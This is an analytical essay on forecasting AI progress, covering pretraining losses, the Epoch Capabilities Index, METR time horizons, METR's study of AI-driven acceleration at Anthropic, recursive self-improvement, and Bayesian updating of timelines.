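Some people building the models expect further improvements to overcome the remaining weaknesses. In late 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses, which he called log-perplexity. According to his account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems that its staff had thought about for years when the figure fell to about 0.76. Pachocki thinks a similarly sudden change is plausible in AI research, and he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

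The results in mathematics are real, but they're a weak basis for predicting the next ability. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chart shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and the far more capable GPT-5.2. If so, ability can rise a great deal while loss barely changes, and a fall in loss may come with improvements that have other causes. (A change in how the models divide text into tokens may also have affected the comparison.) Software can also check mathematical proofs, while judging which AI experiments are worth the money is one of the things OpenAI's researchers think they still do better than models.

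Others expect AI to reach human level indirectly. The AI Futures Project, whose views Mowshowitz summarises in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes between an AI that can take over AI research and one that can do all white-collar work. The first could help build the second even if it still learned less efficiently than a person, a possibility Dwarkesh Patel finds implausible. The group's members think an AI that can take over research is likely in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below half. OpenAI's figures are directly relevant because they measure ability at AI research.

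LeCun, by contrast, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs an internal model of how the world behaves, learned largely from sources such as video, so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan. He thinks next-token prediction on text won't produce one. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest version of this claim, because a player can't do well in an unfamiliar game without forming some idea of what its actions will do. The results don't show that models could do the same in the physical world, where much of LeCun's evidence about human learning comes from.

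In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the AI researcher and writer Gary Marcus accepted that Claude Mythos Preview was much better at coding than its predecessors but saw no evidence that it was an important step towards broad superintelligence. He argued that its methods probably work best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where software can check the results. OpenAI's uneven success rates partly fit this argument, although its agents did worse at some kinds of programming than at communication, which is harder to check automatically.

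Andrej Karpathy is less pessimistic about the methods than LeCun. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents couldn't yet do the work of an employee or intern because they lacked several abilities, including continual learning, which would let them remember and build on what someone had told them. He thought the problems were solvable but difficult, and he based his estimate mainly on his experience of how long such problems take. OpenAI has since announced its research intern, but that system works on well-defined tasks under human direction, whereas Karpathy meant one that could learn a job as a new employee does.

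## How fast AI is improving and what is driving it

If AI research is now moving faster, Karpathy's experience of how long hard problems take is a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. A faster pace could also support premise 5, that gains can continue without new data, because AI systems that do research might find the new methods those gains would require.

Most of the evidence on pace comes from two measures that cover several generations of models, the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon.

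### Joining many benchmarks into one score

A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show a trend, because early models get almost everything wrong and a few years later the best ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI's index avoids this by linking benchmarks through models that have taken more than one. Suppose an old model has taken tests A and B, and a new model has taken tests B and C. Their scores on test B show how far apart the models are, and researchers can use that gap to work out how much harder test C is than test A. The index includes 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

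The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index built only from mathematics tests. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If $a_j$ is 1, a model one unit better has a 73% chance, and one two units better has 88%. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

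The points have no natural meaning, so a model at 150 isn't 15% more intelligent than one at 130. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, including leaked questions and practice on the same kind of task. Scores also depend on the mix of tests. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes benchmarks that aren't public. Todd's best guess is that the AECI gives more weight to coding and to long tasks done with tools, while the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics.

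Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. The rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September 2026 is about 15 points a year. The best score has since reached 173, which brings the average rise since GPT-5 to about 18 points a year. That may be a slight acceleration, but two scores are too few to establish one.

### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

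METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR pooled three sets of tasks to cover models from GPT-2 onwards. The easiest set has 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems that can take an expert eight hours. METR measures how long skilled people need for each task and treats that time as the task's difficulty.

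The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. These estimates imply a $\beta$ of about 0.58. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, the model's 95% horizon would be under two minutes. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that nobody has published the trend at 95% or 99%, and that all the tasks are software development. A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can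 do most things a person can do in five hours.

The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on which models the trend line includes. In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. An online post about the update, *METR Time Horizons*, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute later estimated that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months.

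| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original trend, from 2019 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| *METR Time Horizons* | about 3.6 months | 10 times |
| AI Security Institute, 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 7 times |

All the newer estimates are much faster than the original trend, but sevenfold and 17-fold annual growth lead to very different forecasts. In March 2026, METR found that a modelling assumption had inflated recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

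AI time horizons are now too long for METR's test to measure well. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs long tasks that the model often fails, and Todd puts the longest task in the set at about 30 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that level unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, mentions the same caution, which many excited reactions to the result left out.

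The 80% horizon is still a usable measure because models fail more of the tasks at that standard. Before METR published a figure for Mythos, Todd used its AECI score to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours. METR's estimate was about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was about one hour roughly two months earlier, so the horizon had doubled twice in a period when even the 89-day trend predicts less than one doubling. Mythos was well ahead of trend on this measure, though it is one model and the estimates are noisy.

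### A jump or a steeper slope

A model that is ahead of trend may reflect a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index that normally rises 10 points a year rises 30 points in two years. A new technique may have added 10 points once, on top of the usual 20, or the rate may have doubled after the first year, so that the index rose 10 points and then 20. The average is 15 points a year in both cases, but a forecaster should expect a rise of 10 points next year if the jump was a one-time event and 20 if the rate has doubled.

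In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for both kinds of change in four measures: its general index, its mathematics index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and results from a programming test called WeirdML V2. A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, from one straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date, and checked how well each predicted the next six months. It then added one result at a time, repeating the fit and the check, until it reached the end of the data.

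On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models were better from the start and improved two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a set-up that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, so the acceleration may be real but concentrated in the fields where post-training works best. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

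Epoch AI doesn't attribute the change to any single cause. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, more inference compute and long written reasoning within a few months of each other, so the trend lines can't separate their effects. Teaching models to reason at length is the sort of change that produces a jump, while the steeper slope could come from the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* argued that this growth would have to slow once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of the total, and expected horizons to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

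Release dates can distort both the jump and the slope. If a company finishes two models six months apart but holds the first back for four months and the second for one, the releases are only three months apart, and progress looks twice as fast as it was. A company that starts releasing models more often can also affect a trend, because each release adds a data point. Epoch AI corrected for the number of releases by repeating its analysis with a value for every day, drawing straight lines between record-setting releases, and reached the same broad conclusions. This method doesn't correct for changes in how long companies hold models back.

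Todd, for example, describes Mythos's AECI score as six months of progress in two months, but notes that it would be three months if Anthropic took another month to release the model fully. Unreleased models have no release date, so anyone who adds them to a trend has to date them by some earlier event, such as the end of training, which can make recent progress look faster.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

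Public scores can't show why a company is improving faster, so four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German version of the opening of METR's report, their material included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was helping, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Anthropic declined a few of METR's data requests.

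In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, which since October 2025 has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

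The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR also had data on an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic's estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies its release) was 1.7 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the internal models rule out the argument that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, which one could make from public models alone.

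The 1.9 figure doesn't depend much on the details of the calculation. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR tried different statistical methods, changed the set of benchmarks and left out particular models, and nearly every version gave about the same answer. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.)

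METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, but compute may still have been important. If a company's compute grows fourfold every year, that growth may account for a large share of each year's progress, but it can't explain why progress sped up.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but warned that this figure is very uncertain. If the effects of AI and other causes simply add up, a company improving at twice its old rate would have improved at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI help. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. CNA adds that METR judged AI unable as yet to make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. Most of the benefit came from AI assisting people. Anthropic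 classed about a quarter of its research work in August as led by Claude, with people supervising.

#### What the public can check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

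METR also depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives a similar offer must withdraw. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its staff held shares in Anthropic at the time.

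Anthropic said in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR judged that the report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A factor of two matters because Anthropic had promised stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since told investors, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it has reached that two-to-one threshold.

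METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions that the AECI measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But some growth rates may have risen further very recently, and the index sometimes misses real gains. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where score growth hasn't sped up much even though models have begun to solve famous open problems.

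#### Whether new data contributed

METR saw no limit on data, algorithms, training compute or compute for experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the limits changed several times as it learned more. The finding is little evidence of whether the data changed, because a company adding large amounts of new data every month would also have no shortage.

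Rodriguez says that a trove of new data might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. That is reasonable for one large purchase of data, but a steady flow of new reinforcement learning tasks could sustain the acceleration, and AI systems can help build those tasks. The resulting progress would count as AI speeding up research, but it would also come from new data. METR's public findings therefore don't support premise 5, even if AI is responsible for 80% of the acceleration.

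### Other explanations for Anthropic's scores

Toby Ord, the philosopher who argued that reinforcement learning scales poorly, thinks the AECI scores may include a one-off jump. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually produce a jump of this kind. After allowing for it, he finds that scores are rising only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

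Todd had made a similar argument in the spring, when Mythos was the only sign of an acceleration. He considered four explanations for its score. First, it might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging on the index. Second, the company might have increased its training compute by an amount it couldn't repeat, since a price about five times as high suggested a model about five times as large. Third, models might have acquired general skills that make longer tasks progressively easier. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. He thought the first two most plausible.

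METR's finding on training compute and Ord's account could both be right, though they seem to conflict. A company's total training compute could grow steadily while the size of its largest model stays the same for two years and then jumps. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz described Claude Mythos as roughly what one would expect given the time that had passed and a renewed ability to make models larger.

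The later internal models are the best reason to think a jump isn't the whole explanation, since a jump at Mythos wouldn't by itself speed up improvement in the models after it. Rodriguez also relays a reply from Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, that the benchmark scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion and are only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. That may be true, but the public would then have to rely mostly on evidence it can't see.

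The catch-up explanation has some support, because Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models to the tests less than its rivals did. Naam had converted the Mythos score to Epoch AI's scale and found that Claude had moved from well below OpenAI's models to slightly ahead of them, while the field as a whole stayed on trend. Mowshowitz found the comparison informative but thought Claude's own history was the right baseline, because Mythos should have the same relative weaknesses on these tests as earlier Claude models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by it.

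If companies were catching up with one another, one could double its rate of improvement while the frontier advanced at about the same rate as before. This fits the Epoch Capabilities Index reasonably well.

### A smaller acceleration at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own findings in the same month. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a metric similar to METR's main one. OpenAI also says its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62% in a month, and those at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Such heavy use shows that researchers find the tools valuable, but it doesn't show that the company's models are improving faster.

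OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's current test text. This fits the earlier evidence that GPT-4's gain came mainly from pretraining. The loss then hardly changed until after GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning.

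On his reading of the chart, pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If so, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 may have a different base model from GPT-5.2, although all three have the same stated cutoff. That would weaken the best recent example of progress on a fixed base model. Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly a measurement artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that the test text is a small sample.

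The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. METR, by contrast, attributes Anthropic's progress mostly to AI. Although OpenAI's pretraining progress accelerated sharply, overall ability accelerated only slightly by OpenAI's own metric, possibly because gains from post-training were shrinking as gains from pretraining returned.

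### From faster researchers to faster progress

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little thought into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual members do. Todd cites an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI was helping them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

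Todd's essay contains an estimate of how the two kinds of speed-up are related. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that Mythos made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, rather than the 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported. Progress also depends on compute, so Todd reckoned that this would raise the overall pace only 1.2 times. If the relationship is a simple power law,

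$$\text{pace} = (\text{productivity})^{0.39}$$

since $1.6^{0.39} \approx 1.2$. The table applies the same exponent to other estimates.

| Researchers' productivity | Where the figure comes from | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Greenblatt, for Mythos | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | Kwa's minimum, from merged code | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff, for Mythos | 1.7 times |
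| 6 times | needed for a doubling | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | Slack polls, October | 2.6 times |

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) based the estimate from merged code on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He argued that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when a model writes most of it. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

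The exponent is a guess based on one pair of rough numbers, and it would change if compute became scarcer or researchers reorganised their work around AI. But the table shows that a doubling is possible even if the 12-fold figure is wrong. It also shows why AI probably didn't cause the first part of the acceleration. Anthropic's researchers reported only a twofold gain from Opus 4.6, which wouldn't have been enough to produce Mythos so quickly. Anthropic attributed Mythos's gains to human research after interviewing the people involved, though it said this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

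AI's larger role would then have come later in 2026, which is compatible with METR's account. Some people had expected much less. Greenblatt, for example, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, the process could in principle keep accelerating without a further push from outside. METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham and published in July 2026, introduces a paper that models this loop and examines whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

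A simplified calculation shows what strong enough means. Suppose one improvement in AI leads, through faster research, to a further improvement $g$ times as large, which leads to another $g$ times as large as that. The total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

as long as $g$ is less than 1. At $g = 0.5$, the loop doubles the effect of the original improvement and then fades out. If $g$ is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. So AI can make a substantial contribution to its own development without setting off a runaway process.

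In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplified calculation, that puts $g$ between 0.1 and 0.2, so feedback would add 11% to 25% to any improvement. He argued that because ideas get harder to find, keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He also noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might do the same.

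Naam published this in late September, before METR's report, and relied heavily on data from OpenAI. A doubling at Anthropic that was mostly due to AI would suggest stronger feedback than he estimated, while OpenAI's small increase fits his view well. Neither company's figures measure $g$ directly. To measure it, researchers would need to know how much of the extra progress goes into making AI better at research, and how quickly the next improvement becomes harder to find.

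Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, gives practical reasons why the loop should weaken. He accepts that AI is making research much easier, and in March he expected a year or more of rapid progress. But he doubts that each generation will bring a bigger improvement than the last without growing friction, as a runaway process requires. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as the loss on a test text. Building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging others, and the best researchers are valuable because they can make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He expects that as a company adds agents and compute, more of their work will be repetition, and that in hindsight progress will look closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

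One year at twice the old pace is consistent with his view, because he expects AI to be useful and the returns to diminish later. OpenAI's uneven results across tasks are the sort of friction he describes. For example, its agents monitor training runs well but often fail to launch them. His argument is weaker if the next model can learn the tasks that cause this friction. METR saw early signs that AI will soon contribute more without human help. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promises Anthropic's own analysis of its pace within weeks.

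## Which evidence separates the explanations and how far to move a forecast

A forecaster needs to know what produced a gain before extrapolating from it, and most benchmark scores don't show the cause. A model's score will rise if it has learned more from the same text, practised on new tasks, become better at using old abilities or memorised the answers. Evidence helps separate these explanations only if it is more likely under some of them than others.

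| Observation | More learning from the same text | New post-training data | Better elicitation | Contamination or practice for the test | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems newer than all training data | Gain remains | Gain remains on similar problems | Gain remains | Gain from leaks vanishes, gain from practice may remain | Good |
| Pass@k at large k | Rises | Rises if the tasks teach new methods | Hardly changes | Rises on leaked questions only | Open models only |
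| Skills nobody trained for | Broad gain | Gain mostly in related skills | Gain where the ability was already there | No gain | Weak |
| Gains at a fixed inference budget | Remain | Mostly remain | Shrink if they came from longer reasoning | Remain on the test itself | Partial |
| Flattening on one base model, then a jump with the next | Jump with the next base model | Flattening once useful tasks run out | Flattening near the base model's limit, then a jump | No link to the base model | Partial, improving |
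| Real work compared with tests | Both improve | Work improves where the tasks resemble it | Both improve if reliability rises | Tests improve much more | Two companies' records |

These are tendencies, and a real release usually has several causes at once.

### Why the predictions differ

Problems newer than the training data help rule out leaks, but they don't help much in choosing between the other explanations, which all allow for gains on new problems. They don't fully rule out practice for the test either, because practice with multiple-choice questions can help a model answer new ones. Public evidence is best here, since anyone can use recent contests and puzzles or wait for solutions to open problems. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had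 then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, Claude can't have memorised it. But a joint proof doesn't show what the model can do alone, or which part of its training was responsible.

Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, should hardly change at large k if training only drew out existing ability, and should rise if the model learned new methods. The problems have to be new, because a memorised answer would look the same as a new ability. Outsiders can run this test only on open models, but OpenAI or Anthropic could run it internally and publish the results without releasing a base model.

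Better pretraining should help at least slightly with almost everything, including tasks that nobody at the company had in mind, whereas practice tasks should help most with the skills they teach and closely related ones. But it is hard to know which skills nobody trained for. Companies don't publish their lists of tasks, and they keep adding skills, as Patel describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, so a skill that was untrained last year may be on this year's list. To get around this, a tester could invent a task, use it once on the old and new models, and then discard it. The nearest public substitutes give conflicting results. Scores rose very quickly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 but showed no acceleration on the programming test WeirdML.

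Comparing models at the same inference budget shows how much of a gain comes from longer reasoning. Suppose an old model scores 40% when it writes 1,000 tokens per problem and 60% when it writes 10,000, while a new model scores 62% when it writes 10,000. The reported gain is 22 points if the old model is tested at 1,000 tokens, but only 2 if both write 10,000. It is better to compare the models at many budgets than at one, because training may have taught the new model to make good use of long reasoning, which would show only at large budgets. Customers can partly do this for commercial models, since they can often choose how much a model reasons and can see what they pay.

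If elicitation explains most gains, releases that share a base model should improve by less each time, and the same pattern should repeat with the next base model. If practice tasks explain most gains, improvement should also slow somewhat, but later, because new tasks can keep teaching the model new things. Outsiders have had trouble checking this because they didn't know which releases shared a base model.

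The pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 make the check easier. They measure only the base model, and long written reasoning doesn't lower them, though it greatly increases what a model can do. If scores rise while the loss stays flat, the gain probably came from a later stage. Jakub Pachocki, who wrote the post, describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to elicit abilities that pretraining has created. If so, gains from these methods should flatten on each base model. He also acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between the stages, and that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Near that minimum, a small fall in loss could accompany a large gain in ability.

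Other companies can make the same measurement. Mowshowitz reports that Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and got a loss of 0.819, which Microsoft considers close to the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two companies divide text into tokens the same way, so their figures are directly comparable. Companies that divide it differently would have to report the loss per byte instead.

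If contamination or narrow test practice explains the gains, scores should rise much faster than success at ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overstates the length of task that AI can complete in real research by more than 100 times. This doesn't show that contamination is the cause, because vague instructions and changing goals would also reduce success at work, even if the test scores were valid. Better evidence would be whether the gap between tests and work is larger for new models than for old ones. Google's published records cover only one period, so they can't show this. OpenAI's cover several months, but its staff may have given agents harder tasks over time.

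### Updating by odds

Even a forecaster who knew the cause of a gain would still have to decide how far to move. The usual rule is that the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(S\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid S)}$$

Here $F$ is fast progress, meaning human-level AI within five years, $S$ is slower progress, and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more probable the evidence is if progress is fast than if it is slow.

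All the probabilities in the following table are invented. The forecaster starts with a 25% chance of fast progress, or odds of 1 to 3.

| What happens in the next year | Probability if progress is fast | Probability if progress is slow | Likelihood ratio | New chance of fast progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large jump at an unchanged cutoff | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 29% |
| No such jump | 10% | 25% | 0.4 | 12% |
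| An AI learns an unfamiliar job from a few weeks' experience | 30% | 5% | 6 | 67% |

The jump moves the forecast by only four points because it was likely whether progress is fast or slow. More reinforcement learning, a better scaffold or a one-time improvement in training could each produce a large jump even if human-level AI is still decades off. An AI that learns a job is much less likely than the jump, even if progress is fast. But it is very unlikely if progress is slow, so seeing one would move the forecast a long way.

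People also tend to hear about the most impressive release and not the ordinary ones. Suppose that any single release has a 30% chance of looking like a large jump if progress is fast and 20% if it is slow. For a release chosen in advance, a jump has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But if companies make ten independent releases in a year, the chance of at least one jump is

$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 97\%\quad\text{or}\quad 1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\%$$

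so the news that some model jumped has a ratio of only about 1.1. Counting the jumps among all ten releases would be much more informative.

Three independent jumps with a ratio of 1.2 each would together take the forecaster from 25% to 37%. If all three came from the same expansion of reinforcement learning, the second and third would add less, because anyone who knew about the first would already expect them.

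### When evidence points the other way

If a jump raises the forecast, the absence of one has to lower it. In the invented example, the forecaster expects a jump with a probability of about 79%, and the two possible results average out to the starting point:

$$0.7875\times 28.6\%+0.2125\times 11.8\%\approx 25\%$$

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concludes from this that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their confidence in a claim will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold. A forecaster who is sure that next year's models will be frightening enough to make them double their estimate should raise it now.

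Pretraining's apparent stall in 2025 tested this rule. Larger training runs had beaten expectations up to GPT-4, which led many people to move their forecasts earlier. To be consistent, the same people should have moved their forecasts later when the gains seemed to run out, but few seemed to do so. Success and failure don't in general have to move a forecast by equal amounts, though some people said they should. In the example, a jump raises the forecast by 4 points and its absence lowers it by 13, and the two balance only after each is weighted by its probability. People also didn't have to return all the way to what they believed before GPT-3, because longer reasoning had meanwhile turned out to be more useful than expected.

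One reply is that pretraining only has to produce a base model good enough for reinforcement learning to take it the rest of the way to human-level intelligence, perhaps by turning it into a system that can automate AI research. On this view, what matters is the remaining distance, which past progress has permanently shortened. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that reinforcement learning can cover that distance, and nobody knows how long it is. Someone who had expected pretraining to cover most of it should still have moved their forecast to a later date.

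The disappointment with GPT-4.5 may also need little explanation. GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-4.5 probably took closer to 10 times as much as GPT-4. Because these gains grow with the logarithm of compute, that is half the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a modest improvement was likely whether or not pretraining still worked. The disappointment therefore had a likelihood ratio not far from 1.

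OpenAI's pretraining losses then fell steeply in 2026, so anyone who had lengthened a forecast because of the stall should have reversed at least part of that change. During the stall, scores rose through post-training. Those gains are evidence about post-training, and believers in rapid progress can't also count them as a success for scaling up base models.

### How much a faster pace changes the date

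METR's time horizon gives a way to turn pace into dates. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16}\approx 3.4$$

The table gives the time this would take at three doubling times from METR and others. It also includes a working year of 2,000 hours and the effect of a single improvement that immediately doubles the horizon from 16 to 32 hours.

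| Starting point and target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours to a working month | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 22 months |
| 32 hours to a working month | 2.4 | 7 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| 16 hours to a working year | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 45 months |
| 32 hours to a working year | 6.0 | 17 months | 24 months | 38 months |

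A one-time doubling of the task horizon, such as from a better scaffold, brings every target forward by one doubling time. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gain is four months, whether the target is month-long or year-long tasks. A faster trend shortens every later doubling, so it brings more distant targets forward by more. If the doubling time falls from 196 days to 89, models reach month-long tasks about a year earlier and year-long tasks about two years earlier.

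This is why a forecast depends on the cause of a jump. Someone who mistakes a one-off gain from elicitation for a faster trend may move a distant date forward by years when the evidence justifies a few months. The opposite mistake would make the forecast too late by the same amount. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, the date moves even closer. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings would take about 21 months instead of 28.

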